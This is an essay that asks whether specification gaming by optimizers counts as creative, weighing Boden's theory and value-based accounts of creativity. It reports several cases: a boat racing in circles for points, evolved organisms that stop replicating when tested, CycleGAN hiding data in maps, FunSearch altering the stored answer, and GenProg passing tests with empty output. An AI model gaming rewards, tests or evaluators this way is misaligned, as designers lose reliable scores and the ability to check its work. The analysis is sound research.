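# Is Loophole-Finding by Optimizers Creative? Creativity Theory Applied to Specification Gaming

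## What creativity means and what an optimizer's loophole is

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the measure a system's designers specified without producing the result they wanted. It occurs wherever a program searches for high scores. For example, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooks its legs together and slides along the ground. Researchers often describe such results as ingenious or creative, even while counting them as failures. Whether "creative" is the right word depends on what creativity is, and philosophers and psychologists have developed definitions precise enough to apply to these cases.

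### Objectives and intentions

An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats the cycle for many generations. A reinforcement learner works by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in skills such as mathematics and coding.

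The objective is the score, reward or fitness function exactly as written. Designer intent is the outcome that the designers wanted this score to stand for. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call this reward hacking. An exploit is one particular solution of this kind. People produce exploits too, and Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material.

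Their main machine example involves a robot arm and two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the arm to put the red block on top of the blue one, but they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block over, which is easier than picking it up and setting it on the blue one. If the two blocks are the same size, this raises the bottom face as high as stacking would. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller objective would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out such requirements because a person who sets out to stack two blocks doesn't need to be told them.

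*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, sorts the cases by where the fault lies. Sometimes the reward is wrong, as with the Lego block. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the program's environment has a bug or an omission that lets the program skip the challenge. The sliding robot is one of these cases, because its designers made incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. The boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment specify the task together.

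Stronger learning methods have not solved the problem. Dharna and colleagues report the same failures in current large models and think that the models' new abilities can make these failures worse. Krakovna and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. When an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, and the poorer one may end up closer to what the designers wanted. On this account, optimizers get better at finding loopholes as they get better at everything else, which is part of why people so readily call loophole-finding ingenious.

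### CoastRunners

Perhaps the best-known exploit comes from a boat-racing game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training a reinforcement learner on CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

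The agent (a program that acts in an environment, though the term doesn't imply that it has intentions) found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, and it never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can earn by completing the course normally, but this is not evidence of skill at racing.

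Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, unless they have a form that theorists call potential-based. Leaving aside the discounting of future rewards, this means that the designer assigns each state *s* of the game a number Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s′* earns Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). These differences add up to zero around any closed loop, so a boat that returns to its starting state gains nothing. But the targets in the lagoon reappear, so the boat earns more reward with each lap, and going in circles earns more than finishing the race.

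The reward alone does not explain the exploit. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. They also note that a human player can rank goals and treat the points as secondary, whereas the algorithm had only the points.

The case is useful because so little went wrong in the ordinary sense. The boat earned every point under the game's own scoring rules, without corrupting the game's memory or passing through a wall. The designers did not want the result, even though it scored very high on the measure they had chosen.

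### New, surprising and valuable

The most influential definition of creativity among researchers interested in computer creativity is probably that of the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), she defines creativity as the capacity to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. Her examples include scientific theories, jokes, recipes, vacuum cleaners and penny-whistles. She thinks we should ask how creative something is, and in which way, rather than whether it is creative. Boden leaves aside whether a computer could "really" be creative and asks whether its results at least appear to be, so we can apply her criteria to a program without first settling what, if anything, the program understands.

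Psychologists mostly use a shorter definition: a creative product is one that is both novel and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports that this is so widely accepted among them that they call it the standard definition, and that "valuable" may mean useful, effective or appropriate to the task. The creativity entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar definition, novel and effective, and adds that what counts as either depends on time, culture and the evaluator's background.

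Boden distinguishes two senses in which a creative idea can be new. It is P-creative, or psychologically creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative, or historically creative, if so far as we know nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to somebody knitting up a ravelled sleeve. It would be odd to call the girl unimaginative because Shakespeare had the idea first, unless somebody had given her the parts of the comparison. Similarly, Newton's calculus would have been P-creative even if Leibniz had developed it before him. Everything H-creative is also P-creative, and Boden regards P-creativity as the one to study to understand how people come up with ideas.

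The CoastRunners example easily passes this part of the test. The agent learned from the score, not from recordings of human play, so the lagoon circuit was new to it. Whether a human player had driven the same circle years earlier affects only H-creativity. As for surprise, Clark and Amodei call the behaviour unexpected.

Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise, each corresponding to a way of being creative, and builds the rest of her theory on them. An event may be surprising because it is improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. An idea may be surprising because it fits a familiar way of thinking, although nobody had noticed that it did. Or an idea may seem impossible, so that people wonder how anyone could have thought of it.

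### Conceptual spaces and three kinds of creativity

Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Pegasus, for example, is a horse with wings. Boden argues that a combination has value only if some intelligible link connects its parts, so mixing ideas at random is not enough. She thinks computers can easily put two ideas together but have great difficulty picking out the pairs that have a point.

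The other two kinds of creativity depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought that some social group knows and values, such as the limerick, a school of painting, or a theory in chemistry. One can think of it as a set of basic elements and rules for combining them. The rules determine what is possible. Noughts-and-crosses allows so few moves that players have made every one countless times, while chess allows a finite but astronomically large number. According to *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), the rules of a space are usually largely or even wholly implicit. For example, speakers follow English grammar without being able to state it, and people stack blocks the right way up without having a rule about it.

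Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules already allowed. Dickens described Scrooge as a "squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Few writers would have thought of putting seven adjectives before one noun, but English grammar sets no limit on their number. Boden compares exploratory creativity to a driver leaving the motorway for a small road and finding a village that was on the map but that the driver didn't know existed.

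Transformational creativity changes the rules that determine which ideas are possible. Boden's standard example is how the nineteenth-century chemist Friedrich von Kekulé worked out the structure of benzene. If organic molecules must be strings of carbon atoms with two loose ends, no search among them will find a ring. Kekulé replaced the constraint "open curve" with "closed curve", which let chemists draw a structure that had been impossible. The change also opened up aromatic chemistry, which they explored for many years. Boden regards such changes as the deepest form of creativity, but she does not look down on exploration, which she thinks takes up most of the working life of even the greatest artists and scientists.

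Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is not very sharp. Any change to a rule, however trivial, makes possible something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental or just a tweak. She would count tweaks as exploration. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, found her writings unclear about which rules define a space in the first place, and tried to settle the question with a formal version.

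### Two questions about the boat

The definitions are first hard to apply to CoastRunners when they require value. Boden recognized that value is the hard part for machines. Evolutionary programs that breed pictures can easily produce startling new forms, but she observed that a person still had to pick the best ones in each generation, because nobody could state our aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. In better-regulated fields, such as the design of new molecules, people often could state the criteria, so the program could do the selecting. A reward function is one such criterion. The CoastRunners researchers chose one, and the program used it to select a behavior that they then rejected.

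The standard definition does not say whose verdict should stand. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, argues that nothing is effective absolutely, but only relative to some norm, that is, to some goals, criteria or values. He contrasts Betty, a New Caledonian crow that made a tool to reach food, with Vincent van Gogh. Betty's tool was effective because it got Betty the food. When people call Van Gogh creative, they are measuring the paintings against the history of art and the norms of present-day connoisseurs, and the painter's own opinion of them hardly enters into it. Both count as creative, but by different norms. By the norm of the game's score, the lagoon circuit is better than anything a racing boat can do, and by the norm of the race it is worthless. Is a solution valuable if only the score says so? (Some philosophers would reply that creativity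 does not require value at all.)

The other difficulty is deciding whether an exploit, if it is creative at all, explores a space or changes its rules. Boden restated her definitions in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), and a comment beneath it illustrates the distinction with rugby. A team that invents a new tactic within the laws of the game is exploring, while the International Rugby Board is transforming the game when it rewrites the laws because play has become too slow or too dangerous. The CoastRunners boat resembles the team in that the program permitted every turn it made and awarded every point, much as English grammar permitted Dickens's adjectives. But its solution also dropped an assumption that Clark and Amodei had taken for granted, that a boat in a race would go round the course, and in this it has something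 in common with a carbon chain that closes into a ring.

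## The view that exploits are creative discoveries

Many researchers who work with optimizers are willing to call the lagoon circuit creative without appealing to a theory of conceptual spaces. They cite two large collections of examples and argue that the same search process produces both loopholes and discoveries.

### Anecdotes from digital evolution

Digital evolution is the study of evolutionary processes that run inside computers. Its researchers have long swapped stories about programs that met a goal in some absurd way. Few of the stories reached print, because a researcher who finds a bug usually fixes it, repeats the experiment and reports only the run that worked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) collects 32 of these anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists.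 They draw on the work of over 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand.

The anecdotes fall into four groups:

- misspecified fitness functions, where the score doesn't capture what the experimenter wanted
- unintended debugging, where a solution exploits a bug in software or hardware
- legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected
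- results that resemble something in nature, such as parasitism

Most of the specification gaming is in the first two groups, but Lehman and colleagues call the results in all four creative.

Lehman and colleagues argue that biological evolution is creative at least in the sense that its solutions "would be deemed as creative if produced by a human". Engineers have yet to build a robot that reliably reproduces itself, and Lehman and colleagues think it would be parochial to call a person who invented one creative but deny evolution the word. They then adopt the standard definition of creativity, original and effective, to avoid a philosophical debate. They concede that evolution lacks foresight and intentions. But it needs only copying, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three, so they see no reason to call only biological evolution creative.

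"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" also compares exploits to the subtle loopholes that lawyers are often called creative for finding. Digital evolution is good at finding similar ones.

Much of this view's appeal comes from the cases themselves. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. Sims wanted them to move across the ground using limbs or snake-like motions, and scored each creature by its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which a fall turns into speed, and some creatures added a somersault to keep going. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

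Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that never moved, so he changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures then improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air as it turned over. The foot was the block that had started out lowest, so the creature got a high score without jumping.

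Charles Ofria used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete, to study how populations become robust to harmful mutations. Ofria needed to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so the system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. After Ofria randomized the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that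 would have outpaced its ancestors.

The case that best fits the word "creative" comes from robotics. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which collects many different solutions instead of a single best one, to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, and they expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The algorithm found a movement in which the arm pushes the box towards its own base, then sweeps quickly across the table and hits the box in a way that forces the fingers apart. The gripper then holds the box firmly, and the arm can carry it to many places. Lehman and colleagues classify this as unintended debugging and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent, but they describe no bug, and the arm really did hold the box. Most people would call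 a person who did this with a broken tool resourceful.

### Move 37 and the hidden photograph

Dharna and colleagues published their sequel in August 2026, with Lehman and Clune again among the authors. It extends the collection from evolutionary algorithms to reinforcement learning, image generation, language models and automated science, and draws on the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen of the 26 anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged tests of whether a model will manipulate or deceive, because they wanted behaviour that researchers came across while working on something else.

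They mainly argue that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. They write that optimization "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". Their best-known example of a breakthrough is a move in the board game Go, and one of their stranger examples of an exploit comes from a program that translates images.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* describes the program's two neural networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts the winner. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, then played thousands more against versions of itself, learning by reinforcement. In the second game against Lee, its Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though Go players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or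 fourth. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, describes learning by self-play as a creative process. The system constantly tries new strategies and keeps whatever works, and millions of these "micro discoveries" can add up to an idea that no human player has had.

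CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without any matching pairs to learn from. It trains one network, *F*, to turn a photograph *x* into a map *Fx*, and another, *G*, to turn a map *y* into a photograph *Gy*. Training imposes two conditions. The first is that the output must look like a real map or a real photograph, and further networks called discriminators check this. The second is that a round trip must lead back to the original image. The training penalty for this is

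‖*GFx* − *x*‖ + ‖*FGy* − *y*‖,

which is the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, plus the same for the map. The hope was that *F* would have to capture the content of the photograph in a meaningful way, so that *G* could work from what the map showed.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and its reconstructions were suspiciously good. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain grey there, yet the dots reappeared perfectly in the reconstruction. An ordinary translation could not have recovered them, because a single map fits a vast number of photographs with different roof colours and tree positions.

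When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast in the apparently blank areas of the map, they found a fine pattern that a real map did not show under the same treatment. They then added noise to the map. A change of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise, which varies only over larger areas, did little harm. *G* was therefore getting most of its information from a faint, fine-grained signal rather than from the visible map. It also became more sensitive to such signals as training went on, so the two networks had developed the code together. Chu and colleagues say the model had learned to "cheat".

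In both cases, the designers specified a score and left the method open. AlphaGo had to win games, and CycleGAN had to produce realistic images that could be converted back into the originals. Training then changed the networks little by little in whatever direction improved the score. Neither score penalized departures from the habits people bring to the task, so AlphaGo could play on the fifth line, and *F* could vary the grey of a roof as long as the discriminator accepted the map. Both results scored well, and specialists had to study them before they understood them.

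The two cases differ in what the score was for. People play Go to win, so AlphaGo's designers wanted moves that helped it win. But nobody needed CycleGAN to reconstruct a photograph they already had. Reconstruction was a proxy for meaningful translation, and the hidden signal let the networks reconstruct the photograph without translating it meaningfully. Somebody who wanted to conceal one picture inside another would have been pleased with the same networks. This supports Dharna and colleagues, since the breakthrough and the exploit differ here in what people wanted, and the search had no access to that information.

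AlphaGo and CycleGAN are quite different programs, so a single system that produces both kinds of result is better evidence. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, has a language model write and revise short programs, which an automatic evaluator runs and scores. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line, and it found new solutions. They then noticed a symmetry in some of its high-scoring code and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which led to the largest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years.

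Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also produced a variety of hacks over time. Some programs returned complex numbers to an evaluator designed for ordinary ones. In another case, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. The same kind of model, loop and selection method produced both the hacks and the record result. Unlike the hacks, however, the record result also depended on people who read the code and saw what was interesting about it.

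### Ingenuity from one perspective, failure from another

Krakovna and colleagues offer a more modest version of the view. Somebody who develops reinforcement learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can achieve whatever objective it is given, so it doesn't matter whether a high score on an Atari game comes from a loophole. From this perspective, specification gaming is "a good sign" because it demonstrates the algorithm's ingenuity. For somebody who wants the Lego blocks stacked, however, the flipped block is a failure, which Krakovna and colleagues blame on the task specification rather than the algorithm.

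"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" puts unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 at the other. A solution's place depends on how well the specification captured what people wanted, and the article says there is no objective way to distinguish exploits from creative solutions.

The same people can hold both perspectives at once. Dharna and colleagues describe a project in which a reinforcement learner controlled the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did this by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher, recalls that the physicists agreed the controller had found a new strategy but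 asked the team not to use it again.

The claim that exploits show ingenuity assumes that they are hard to find, but they are often easier to find than the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues give this as a reason why evolution so often leads to loopholes. A creature needs a good deal of coordination to walk but none to fall over. Similarly, some agents in the video game StarCraft II won their battles by leaving the area where they were in control. Exploits of this kind are poor evidence of a powerful algorithm. The fine signal in CycleGAN's maps is much better evidence, because two networks had to develop a code that the discriminator would not catch. Some exploits do show ingenuity, but one has to look at the mechanism to tell which.

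### What a shared process can prove

Even if Dharna and colleagues are right about the process, its products need not all have the same status. The training that led to Move 37 also led to many ordinary moves that nobody calls creative. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over thousands of years before it began to replace some of them with its own. In Boden's terms, the rediscoveries were P-creative at most. If one process can produce both ordinary and brilliant moves, then whether a product is creative must depend on something other than the process, and exploits could just as well turn out not to be creative.

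The argument does answer the objection that an exploit is "just optimization". Somebody who accepts that Move 37 was creative can't dismiss CycleGAN's hidden signal on those grounds, because Move 37 came from optimization too. They would need a different objection, most likely that the signal wasn't useful to anybody.

They could also deny that either was creative. *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) denies that AlphaGo is creative because its process "runs entirely according to human-set rules". That reasoning would rule out every exploit as well. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls Move 37 creative but thinks that true original invention would require something more, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. Neither Move 37 nor any exploit described here comes close to that.

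### Who does the deeming?

Lehman and colleagues propose testing whether people would deem a result creative if a human had produced it. The test depends on people's judgment, and experts disagree even about the most famous case, Move 37. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on contests between humans and game-playing programs, reports that The Washington Post asked experts what the move implied about creativity. Pedro Domingos thought it was creative, while Kaplan, another expert, attributed it to clever programming.

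Lee Sedol had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but he changed his mind when he saw the move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, also argues more generally that Go has so many possible positions that a program must be creative and not just calculative. That argument would apply to any program that does well in a very large space, whether or not its solutions are welcome. His first reaction is better evidence because it was to a particular move that he was well qualified to judge.

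The two collections classify similar behaviors differently. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which researchers wanted the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, including no contact at all. The researchers thought walking without foot contact was impossible, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this under unexpected yet valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that learned to slide on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground, after the researchers removed a rule that ended each trial when the robot fell. They list this under exploited environments and call the elbow walk a similar exploit. Lehman and Clune helped write both papers, so the same researchers have called one gait a legitimate solution and later an exploit, which makes the label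 an unreliable guide to what the robot did.

Imagining a human producer raises a further difficulty, because we usually judge people by more than their output. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, once had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg's solution was to return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. We might call the same code witty if a programmer handed it in as a joke, but we would more likely call it cheating if they handed it in as finished work. Our judgment depends on the programmer's intent, which is left unspecified when we are asked only to imagine a human producer.

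The comparison with lawyers has a similar weakness. A lawyer normally finds a loophole for a client, who is pleased with it. In specification gaming, the designer is in the client's position, and the loophole is in the designer's own instructions. A closer comparison is a builder who follows the wording of a contract but leaves the owner with a useless house. Some people would call that builder creative, but they probably wouldn't mean it as praise.

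### What collected anecdotes can prove

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. Their method can't establish this, because they asked for surprising stories and picked the best, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. For the same reason, the collection is weak evidence that exploits in general are surprising. Lehman and colleagues offer no formal proof. They suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but this too would depend on self-reports.

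Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what an observer expected, so it depends partly on the observer. They warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable, and reasonably ask them to make allowances for the original experimenters. But expectations also change with experience. They say that seasoned researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will produce, although it still sometimes surprises them. Chu and colleagues write that CycleGAN's strategy is less surprising than it first seems, once one realizes that no exact one-to-one translation between photographs and maps exists.

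Selection matters much less if the claim is only that some exploits are creative. One good case is enough to support that claim, and first-hand accounts with a known mechanism are the right kind of evidence. The forced-open gripper is a strong candidate because it was unexpected and moved the box.

Dharna and colleagues also point out that different methods find similar exploits. Reinforcement learners have found exploits like those of Sims's falling creatures, and the hip-sliding humanoid came years after the elbow-walking robot. They take this as evidence that specification gaming doesn't depend on any particular algorithm, which seems right. But the repetition also makes the later cases less original. Each gait was new to the system that learned it, so it can still count as P-creative, but a researcher who had read the 2018 collection would have had good reason to expect that a robot with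 no penalty for falling over might learn to move without using its feet.

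## The view that an exploit has no creative value

The hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps was new and surprised the people who found it. If Move 37 was creative and the signal wasn't, the obvious reason is that the move was useful. A critic who requires value as well as novelty can therefore accept everything Lehman, Clune and their colleagues say about the ingenuity of optimizers and still deny that exploits are creative.

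### Original nonsense

Philosophers often trace the value condition to Immanuel Kant. *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) describes genius as a talent for producing things for which no definite rule can be given, so originality is its primary property. But Kant adds that there can also be "original nonsense", so the products of genius must be exemplary too. They don't imitate anything, but other people must be able to use them as models or as a standard of judgment. According to Gaut and Livingston's *The Creation of Art* (2003), Kant was thinking of the German Sturm und Drang artists, who strove to be original but lacked the talent to produce anything worthwhile.

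The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Alison Hills and Alexander Bird dispute the usual reading of this passage. In any case, Kant's claim concerns only fine art. He denied genius even to Newton, on the grounds that other people could learn to follow each of Newton's steps.

Applying Kant's test to exploits anyway gives mixed results. Karl Sims treated the falling creatures as a problem to fix, not as a model of how to move. But a roboticist with a jammed gripper might well copy the arm that forced its own fingers open. Exploits are also not usually nonsense. A random string of letters meets no standard, whereas the CoastRunners boat timed its circle to the reappearance of three targets. Kant gives a reason to think that novelty is not enough, but somebody still has to show that exploits offer nothing else.

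### Why novelty is not enough

One reason for requiring value is that novelty is easy to achieve. Anybody can type a string of letters that nobody has typed before. In *Explicating ‘creativity’*, Livingston imagines a chess player who invents an elaborate opening with the rook's and bishop's pawns that loses to any moderately skilled opponent. Most of us would hesitate to call the opening creative, even if it was new. Livingston also cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who compared novelty to a zero in arithmetic, which has no value alone but increases the value of the figures it joins.

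The point applies especially to evolutionary algorithms, because most of their random changes are useless. If novelty were enough for creativity, the first random population would be as creative as anything that evolved from it.

Another reason is that "creative" is a term of praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it with "progress", which we apply only to changes for the better. "Carburettor" has no such restriction, since a broken carburettor is still a carburettor. If "creative" works like "progress", then something new but worthless isn't creative.

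Some philosophers have developed this into the claim that creativity is a thick concept. Bernard Williams introduced the term in ethics for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as courage and cruelty. If we call Maria dogmatic, for example, we describe her as holding strong beliefs and criticize the way she holds them. If we approved, we would describe her differently, perhaps as faithful to her beliefs. Similarly, when we call an idea creative, we credit it with a worth tied to its novelty.

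The philosopher Catherine Elgin's invented word "gred" helps explain what "bound up" means. Something is gred if it is good and red. A red mitten that keeps a hand warm is gred, even though its colour has nothing to do with its warmth. On the thick view, creativity is different, because a product can't qualify as creative by being new in one respect and useful in an unrelated one.

The case against exploits is considerably stronger when the novelty is itself the fault, as it was for the designers in the lagoon circuit and the Lego solution. The boat did something new by leaving the course and driving in circles, which made the circuit useless as a way of racing. In the Lego task, the new behavior was that the arm turned the block over instead of stacking it.

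### An argument against every exploit

These ideas suggest an argument that would cover all exploits at once:

1. An exploit, by definition, does not achieve the outcome that its designers intended.
2. The value of a solution is how well it achieves that outcome.
3. So an exploit has no value.
4. Nothing is creative unless it has value.
5. So no exploit is creative.

This argument applies the theorists' conditions to exploits, though none of the philosophers discussed here draws its conclusion. The first premise comes from Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, and the fourth is the value condition. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which connects these two.

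The argument has some initial plausibility because we often judge work this way. A teacher may give no marks to a brilliant essay that answers the wrong question.

### Failing at a task and being worthless

Even if we accept the second premise, step 3 does not quite follow, because an exploit that fails to achieve the intended outcome may still achieve part of it. The robot that hooked its legs together did move across the ground, and people usually want a walking robot to get somewhere. If a solution's value depends on how well it achieves the intended outcome, the robot's slide has a little value.

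Even a complete failure can be valuable to some people. Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of flying machines did not lead to a human-powered machine that could fly by flapping its wings. But they extended earlier studies of flight and helped to show that people have too little power for their weight to fly as birds do, although they might be able to glide. Defenders of the thick view use this case to argue that a creative product need only be valuable in some way, relative to the aims and standards of some community. A new scientific model, for example, may have this limited value because it makes a tradition's assumptions easier to see, leads to further work, or helps people explore something they don't yet understand.

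Exploits are rather good at exposing assumptions. The flipped block showed that nobody had specified which way up it should be. Charles Ofria's organisms showed that the inputs in the test environment never varied. The thick view therefore gives a reason to credit exploits with some value, even though it also sharpened the case against them.

A critic could reply that the value comes from the researchers' diagnosis of the exploit. Engineers learn a lot from a collapsed bridge, but nobody calls the collapse creative. This seems right, since every instructive accident would count as creative if being informative were enough. But a critic who argues this way is no longer claiming that exploits have no value, only that they have the wrong kind. The critic then has to explain which kind creativity requires, and defenders of the value condition give quite different answers.

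### Value to some people

David Novitz, a philosopher of art, set one of the strictest value requirements for creativity. In *Creativity and constraint* (1999), he required that a creative act be intended to have real value for some people and have the potential to do so. In *Explanations of Creativity* (2003), he argued that no act can be both creative and destructive, and that deliberately harmful acts are properly considered destructive. On this view, an ingenious new torture device is not creative.

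Livingston thinks that the later argument relies on two senses of the word. Even if nobody can create and destroy something in the same sense at the same time, it doesn't follow that an invention can't be both creative and sadistic. The torture device need not literally destroy anyone, and destroying bad things can be good. Livingston also raises a dilemma for the earlier condition. If the device's value to the torturer counts as "real value", the condition excludes very little. If it doesn't, the device is a counterexample for anyone who already thinks it creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise calls the denial that torture methods can be creative ad hoc.

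The ban on destructive acts hardly applies to exploits, whichever side of this dispute is right. The boat caught fire in a video game, and nobody meant any harm. Novitz's 1999 condition is more relevant. The lagoon circuit meets the requirement of potential value to some people, since a player who competes for points rather than for places would be glad to know about it. But nobody intended it to have that value, so the condition excludes it, however valuable it may be.

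Novitz had a second reason to exclude exploits. Gaut and Livingston report that he denied that Charles Goodyear's invention of vulcanized rubber was creative, because Goodyear dropped one substance after another into liquid rubber until something worked. Vulcanized rubber was extremely valuable, so Novitz's objection is to trial and error. Reinforcement learners also work by trial and error, so the objection seems to count against AlphaGo's training as much as against the boat's. Other philosophers disagree about the example. Livingston, for example, lists Goodyear's new way of preparing rubber among standard cases of creative achievement.

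### Value as discovery

In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard gives a different account of the value that creativity requires, arguing that creativity is successful exploration. Exploring here means deliberately looking for something new to oneself without knowing in advance how one will find it. A cook who tries out changes to a recipe is exploring a little, while one who follows it to the letter is not. Exploration succeeds when it leads to a discovery, which brings knowledge or understanding. Creativity therefore always has epistemic value, the kind that knowledge and understanding have, whether or not it has any other.

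Brainard tests this on a failed invention, a camera for photographing thoughts that Nikola Tesla proposed in a 1933 interview. Tesla believed that an image formed in the mind must produce a corresponding image on the retina, which a device could record and project on a screen. Hills and Bird, who think that creativity doesn't require value, describe the idea as creative but worthless. Brainard replies that it had some value, because Tesla came to understand what would be possible if certain assumptions were true. His reasoning from those assumptions could be sound even though they were false.

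Brainard treats harmful creativity in the same way. A serial killer who devises new ways to stalk victims gains an understanding of how to do it, and a detective who creatively anticipates the killer's moves gains the same understanding. The two differ enormously in moral value, but their creativity has equal epistemic value.

If Brainard is right, inventors can be creative even if they miss the intended outcome completely or have appalling purposes, as long as they discover something. The CoastRunners researchers learned something from the boat, but Brainard's condition concerns what explorers gain from their own exploration. The program acquired a way of scoring points, and it is debatable whether that amounts to knowledge or understanding. Brainard also thinks that only agents can be creative and that current AI models are not agents, so the account excludes the lagoon circuit. But for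 the same reason, it excludes Move 37 and would exclude the boat even if it had won the race.

The argument therefore has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Its second premise measures value by the designers' intended outcome, but the value in the fourth premise might be understanding, potential benefit to some people, or worth relative to a community's aims. An exploit can fail to produce the intended outcome and still have value in one of these other senses.

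### The designer's standard

Defenders of the argument could close the gap by showing that the designers' standard is the only one that counts. They have a good case for giving it priority. The designers set the task, so it seems natural that they also set the standard for success. Some psychologists define value as appropriateness to the task, and the task in CoastRunners was a race. Points were of no use to the program, and they were useful to the researchers only for what they were supposed to indicate. Without the designers' purpose, the score would be just a number, so it would be odd to judge success by the score when it conflicts with that purpose.

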